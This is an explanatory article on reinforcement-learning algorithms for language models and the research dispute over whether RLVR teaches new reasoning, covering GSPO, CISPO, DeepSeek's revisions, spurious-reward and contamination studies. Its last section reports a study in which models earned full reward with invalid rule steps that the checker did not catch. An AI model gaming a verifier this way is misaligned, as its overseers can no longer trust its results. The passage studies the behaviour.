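GRPO could also be unstable when used to train mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Many large models, including DeepSeek's, are of this type. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that when Alibaba's Qwen team trained a 30-billion-parameter model of this type with GRPO, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update. A token's probability could then jump for reasons unrelated to its quality, and training could collapse beyond recovery. The team first responded by recording which experts the model had used when it wrote an answer and forcing it to use them again during training.

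Their later solution, GSPO, replaces the separate ratio for each token with one for the whole answer:

s = (new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)^(1 / number of tokens)

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 10,000-token answer doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, s is about 1.00007. This is below the Qwen team's upper limit of 1.0004, so GSPO keeps the answer, whereas GRPO would clip that token. If every token instead becomes 0.1% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 22,000 times more probable. GRPO clips nothing in this case, but s is 1.001, so GSPO clips the whole answer.

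Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with a carefully tuned GRPO that still used the expert-recording fix. With the same amount of computation, GSPO learned faster and scored higher on AIME 2024 and two programming tests, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models of mid-2025.

The team's explanation is that per-token ratios are a statistically invalid way to correct for the model having changed since it wrote the answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) casts doubt on this. When its researchers removed GSPO's correction weights and kept only the whole-answer clipping, the learning curves mostly overlapped, so the clipping probably accounts for most of GSPO's effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GSPO also makes little difference with only one model update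 per batch, and shows that TRL users can switch to GSPO by changing one setting.

The Chinese company MiniMax took another route with CISPO, the algorithm it used for *MiniMax-M1* (2025). CISPO caps a token's ratio but, unlike GRPO's clip, keeps the token in the update. Its contribution is:

min(ρ, cap) × advantage × log(probability of the token)

Training treats the capped ratio as a fixed weight. With a cap of 2, a token whose ratio has reached 3 gets a weight of 2, whereas GRPO would ignore it.

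### DeepSeek's own revisions

DeepSeek kept GRPO but changed it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), where the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Like Dr. GRPO, this version doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but it still divides by length. DeepSeek also describes four additions, most of which deal with differences between the model that generated the answers and the model being trained. These differences arise even before any update, because the fast program that generates text and the program that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities.

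1. A corrected KL penalty. The old estimate, x − log x − 1, pulls a token's probability back towards the reference copy with a strength of x − 1. For a token that has become 100 times less probable than in the reference copy, that is 99. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio ρ, which changes the pull to ρ log x, or about 4.6 when ρ is 1. The company adds that mathematics often goes better with a weak penalty or none.
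2. Skipping some wrong answers. If the model has changed so much that a wrong answer is now far less probable than when the model wrote it, training ignores that answer. Correct answers always stay in.
3. Keeping the same experts. Training uses the experts that the model used while writing, much like the Qwen team's first remedy. DeepSeek calls this crucial for stability and has done it since its V3 model of March 2025.
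4. Keeping the same choice of tokens. During generation, DeepSeek excludes very improbable tokens, and it now applies the same exclusions during training.

DeepSeek doesn't report scores with and without each addition, so their individual effects are unknown. Together they supported much longer training. DeepSeek's post-training cost more than 10% as much as its pre-training. By comparison, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% of its base model's pre-training computation, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

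DeepSeek still used GRPO for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, first with SFT and then with GRPO. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model had generated.

### Better results or faster training?

Researchers kept publishing named variants of GRPO, each of which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as GRPO with one or two parts replaced. For example, MC-GRPO compares each answer with the group's median instead of its mean, to reduce noise in groups of only 2 to 4 answers. For most variants, the evidence comes from their inventors, who also choose which version of GRPO to compare them with.

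Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran a larger and more neutral comparison that took over 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and fitted a curve to its success rate on 1,000 held-out ones:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, M is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. An algorithm can thus be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it approaches its ceiling with less computation.

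In early tests, GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. The team then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In these runs, replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same but reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. If M were equal, reaching 90% of the gain would take about 16% more computation with DAPO's loss.

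Numerical precision may explain much of the change. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early tests, and Khatri and colleagues found that losses like GRPO's and DAPO's benefit greatly from this fix. GSPO and CISPO may therefore have done better in the early tests partly because they tolerate rounding errors better. CISPO was also less sensitive to its clipping setting, so it needs less tuning.

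The study also tested Dr. GRPO's objection to dividing by the standard deviation. Results were similar whether the team divided by the group's standard deviation, used the whole batch's, or skipped the division. Whole training recipes did differ, and ScaleRL had a higher performance ceiling than the team's versions of the DeepSeek, DAPO, MiniMax and Magistral recipes (Magistral is a reasoning model from the French company Mistral).

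Gan and colleagues provide a smaller comparison from 2026. They trained two Qwen3 base models for 200 steps on DAPO's problems and averaged the scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.0 | 20.5 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 37.7 | 18.5 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 41.5 | 24.6 |
| GSPO | 34.6 | 41.9 | 24.3 |

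DAPO and GSPO are nearly tied. GRPO is less than a point behind on the smaller model and about 4 points behind on the larger one, a real gap but small compared with the overall gain from training. The runs were short, with answers limited to about 4,000 tokens, so GRPO might have caught up later. It did in *TIER* (2026), a study of tool use with Qwen3-8B. DAPO reached a training reward of about 0.9 by step 100, while GRPO stayed near 0.75 until step 350 and approached 0.9 only after step 400. In *TTVS* (2026), GRPO and DAPO both scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 with a 4-billion-parameter model.

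No ranking of the newer variants has held in every setting. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) finds that the effect of working with tokens or whole answers depends on model size. On HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical answers, *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports 45.2 for DAPO, 44.3 for GSPO and 42.4 for CISPO, the reverse of the order in Meta's early tests. For a small model that fits on a few GPUs, plain GRPO without the KL penalty is a reasonable place to start. The case for GSPO or DeepSeek's fixes is strongest for large mixture-of-experts models, where training can collapse.

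## The dispute from April 2025 over what RLVR teaches

Researchers soon used RLVR for more than text-only mathematics and code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used geometry problems with diagrams to train a Qwen model that accepts images. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics. A second language model can check answers that take too many forms for a simple rule to compare. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used one for their harder mathematics problems.

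The research also drew a large audience, judging roughly by views on the social network X. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, each with more than 50,000 views there and some with over 500,000. By then, some researchers doubted that RLVR was teaching models anything new.

### Base models catch up when given more attempts

Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with the base models they were trained from, using pass@k for k up to 1,024. Their mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, DAPO and the Dr. GRPO team.

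At pass@1 the trained models scored higher than the base models, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then scored higher on all six tests. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and image problems. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

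Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model can already find, but does not add new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Distillation from R1, by contrast, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score at every number of attempts per problem, so the model had room to learn more. Six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave very similar results.

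*DeepSeekMath* had found no change in pass@k, while the SimpleRL-Zoo team had found a gain for Mistral-Small-24B, a model that Yue and colleagues did not test. The results of a small test in *What Broke & Why* are consistent with those of Yue's group. Training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64.

A loss of variety probably explains part of this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, but 16 answers from the trained model had only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The researchers then let the base model write the answers and replaced a few of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This hybrid beat the trained model at pass@256, although it has to run both models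 at every step. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from a few token choices, with the loss of variety as a side effect.

#### Lucky guesses

Pass@k at large k can also reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues knew of this risk and read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding an unclear case.

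*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite side. Its researchers counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and they used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. They found that base models often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while trained models scored well even under the strictest version of the check.

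A small judge may favour the tidier style of a trained model, and the hand-checked sample was also small. Programming is a cleaner test because passing a full set of test cases by luck is almost impossible, and the base models caught up there too. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores at large k, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. (Rulin Shao, the first author, is not the Zhihong Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) The model had scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

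| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2024 they produced two thirds of it (10.2 points compared with 15.3). But on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the rewards that ignored correct answers changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Random and wrong rewards also did little for Llama models and for OLMo 2, a family of open models, and often made them worse.

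#### Habits and clipping

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so any real ability they bring out must already be in the model. Shao and colleagues pointed in particular to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run it. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

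Instead of training the model, the team then made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. With correct rewards, the model's use of code first rose, then fell as its reasoning in plain language improved, which suggests that correct rewards taught it more than to use code.

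The team used clipping to explain how random rewards can reinforce a model's existing habits even though GRPO's advantages average zero. Once a token's probability has moved 20% in either direction, clipping stops any further push that way but still allows a push back. A token that is already very likely can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can only block pushes that make it less likely. Random rewards can therefore make the model's most likely choices even more likely.

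Runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain, though some improved or got worse by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but named clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

#### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they tested whether models given the first 60% of each problem could complete the rest word for word.

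| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had memorised many of the problems. AIME 2024, the usual test in the replications, is affected too, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of its 30 problems.

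The team next trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, and it surpassed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues concluded that leaked test problems, not strong mathematical ability, explain the gains from random rewards. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because their new test changed the kind of task as well as removing the leak. Shao's group also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalling answers alone would not explain. Memorised problems and a habit of writing code could both contribute to the gains.

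*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends random-reward experiments by arguing that their training problems do not overlap with Qwen's listed sources. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about leaked test problems. The paper also disputes the clipping account, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are.

Part of the reported gain may come from underestimating the models' scores before RLVR. Chandak and colleagues found that most of the seven papers they examined, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported much lower scores for the starting models than Qwen's own reports or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the starting model did when measured properly. This fits the Dr. GRPO team's finding that an unsuitable template can hide much of a base model's ability.

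The cause was still disputed in October 2026, when the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) called the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), from the same month, found that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has. It found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the effect is not unique to Qwen.

#### What this means for the Qwen replications

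Many of the early replications used only Qwen2.5, so a higher score on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 is weak evidence that their training taught new reasoning. Some of their findings are more reliable. Open-Reasoner-Zero's match with DeepSeek's score still holds, because both started from the same Qwen model and any leaked problems would have helped both. TinyZero used a number game, whose answers a model is less likely to have memorised than those of a published competition. SimpleRL-Zoo's gains with Mistral-Small-24B don't depend on Qwen.

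The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with meaningless rewards as a control. If a new method does only slightly better than random rewards on Qwen, the result is weak evidence for the method.

### Longer training and a larger model

Yue's group left open whether much more training would change their result. NVIDIA's ProRL project argued in May 2025 that it would. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ProRL claimed that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the starting model failed even with extensive sampling.

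Longer training also has limits. *BroRL* (2025) reports that the ProRL v2 model stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. Another 535 steps with 16 answers per question left its mathematics score at about 62% and slightly lowered its score on a set of reasoning puzzles. When the researchers instead sampled 512 answers per question, the model improved again and beat the 16-answer run in less time.

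Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare correct answer. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 15% with 16 answers to 99% with 512. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the questions left without a correct answer are the ones that most need a new way of reasoning.

#### Ring-Zero

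Ring-Zero, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, tested zero RL on a larger base model than DeepSeek's, with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. Tang and colleagues used GRPO's group-based advantages with a loss similar to CISPO, and gradually raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. They kept a weak KL penalty because training collapsed without one in tests on a smaller model. This result contradicts the DAPO team's advice to drop the penalty.

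After this first stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with the 77.9% that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero in *Nature*. It also scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, a newer test less likely to have leaked into its training data. A model with 104 billion parameters reached only about 72% on AIME 2024, despite training for more steps. Zero RL therefore works outside DeepSeek, at R1-Zero's scale and beyond.

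The team also tracked pass@1024 early in training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. The initial rise goes against the pattern Yue's group found in smaller models. But Tang and colleagues say their base model rarely wrote out step-by-step solutions, so some of the rise could come from learning to do that. They describe the discovered abilities as "dormant" in the base model, and conclude that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts that are missing from pretraining. Their result partly challenges Yue's group, since both groups regard the base model as setting the limit.

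### Comparisons under the same conditions

Yang compared 20 released RLVR models, including ProRL v2, with the models they started from, using the same prompts, length limits and answer checker. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Yang split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing: the model completes its answer before it runs out of tokens.
- Reliability: a completed answer is correct more often.
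- Reach: the trained model solves problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Raising the limit often closed the gap between the trained and starting models without further training. On the problems where RLVR helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when Yang allowed them 64,000 tokens.

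For sixteen of the models, the starting model nearly always finished within the training limit. Reliability on physics problems improved in all sixteen, but reach never rose by more than 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For most of them, either the starting model succeeded when given more attempts or the trained model's success did not recur, and only five proved to be real differences.

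At ProRL v2's 8,000-token training limit, its entire physics gain came from finishing more answers. Its reach rises to 6.7 points if problems that the starting model sometimes failed to finish also count as unsolved. Across the models, though, the number of training steps had little relation to reach. Yang's results are good evidence that RLVR adds few new solutions to models that already reason at length. They are much weaker evidence about zero RL, because all 20 starting models had already learned long reasoning.

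#### An artificial language

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols. The language's rules let the model replace a string with a shorter one. For example, if "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "a" in two steps.

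The team then used GRPO to train the model to reduce long strings to a single symbol, rewarding only the right final symbol. They limited answers to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. With training, it learned to solve such problems within 16 attempts by combining steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

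A second experiment, on simplifying logic circuits with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied its shortcuts to new variables, and in 7 of 9 cases it correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

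With a higher token limit, the starting model could probably have solved many of these problems step by step, and Yang would count that part of the gain as finishing within the limit. But the shortcuts were valid procedures that the starting model hardly ever produced. They appeared reliably only when pretraining had included many reductions in a row, so reinforcement learning was building on earlier knowledge.

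The two studies are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. RLVR can combine known steps into methods that the starting model almost never uses, but this seems rare in the released mathematics models. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that new behaviour is most likely on problems near the limit of what the base model can do.

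### Earning the reward with invalid steps

In the artificial language, models could also earn the full reward by making up a replacement that the rules did not allow. The checker confirmed only that the steps were in the right format, followed on from one another and ended at the right symbol.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found many such invalid steps when they fine-tuned the model on its own successful answers, and far fewer when they used GRPO. Suppose 4 of 8 answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 3 of the failures. Fine-tuning reinforces the shortcut because it copies the successes and doesn't use the failures. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the shortcut's total is −1 and training discourages it. If the shortcut were more common in successes than in failures, GRPO would reinforce it too.
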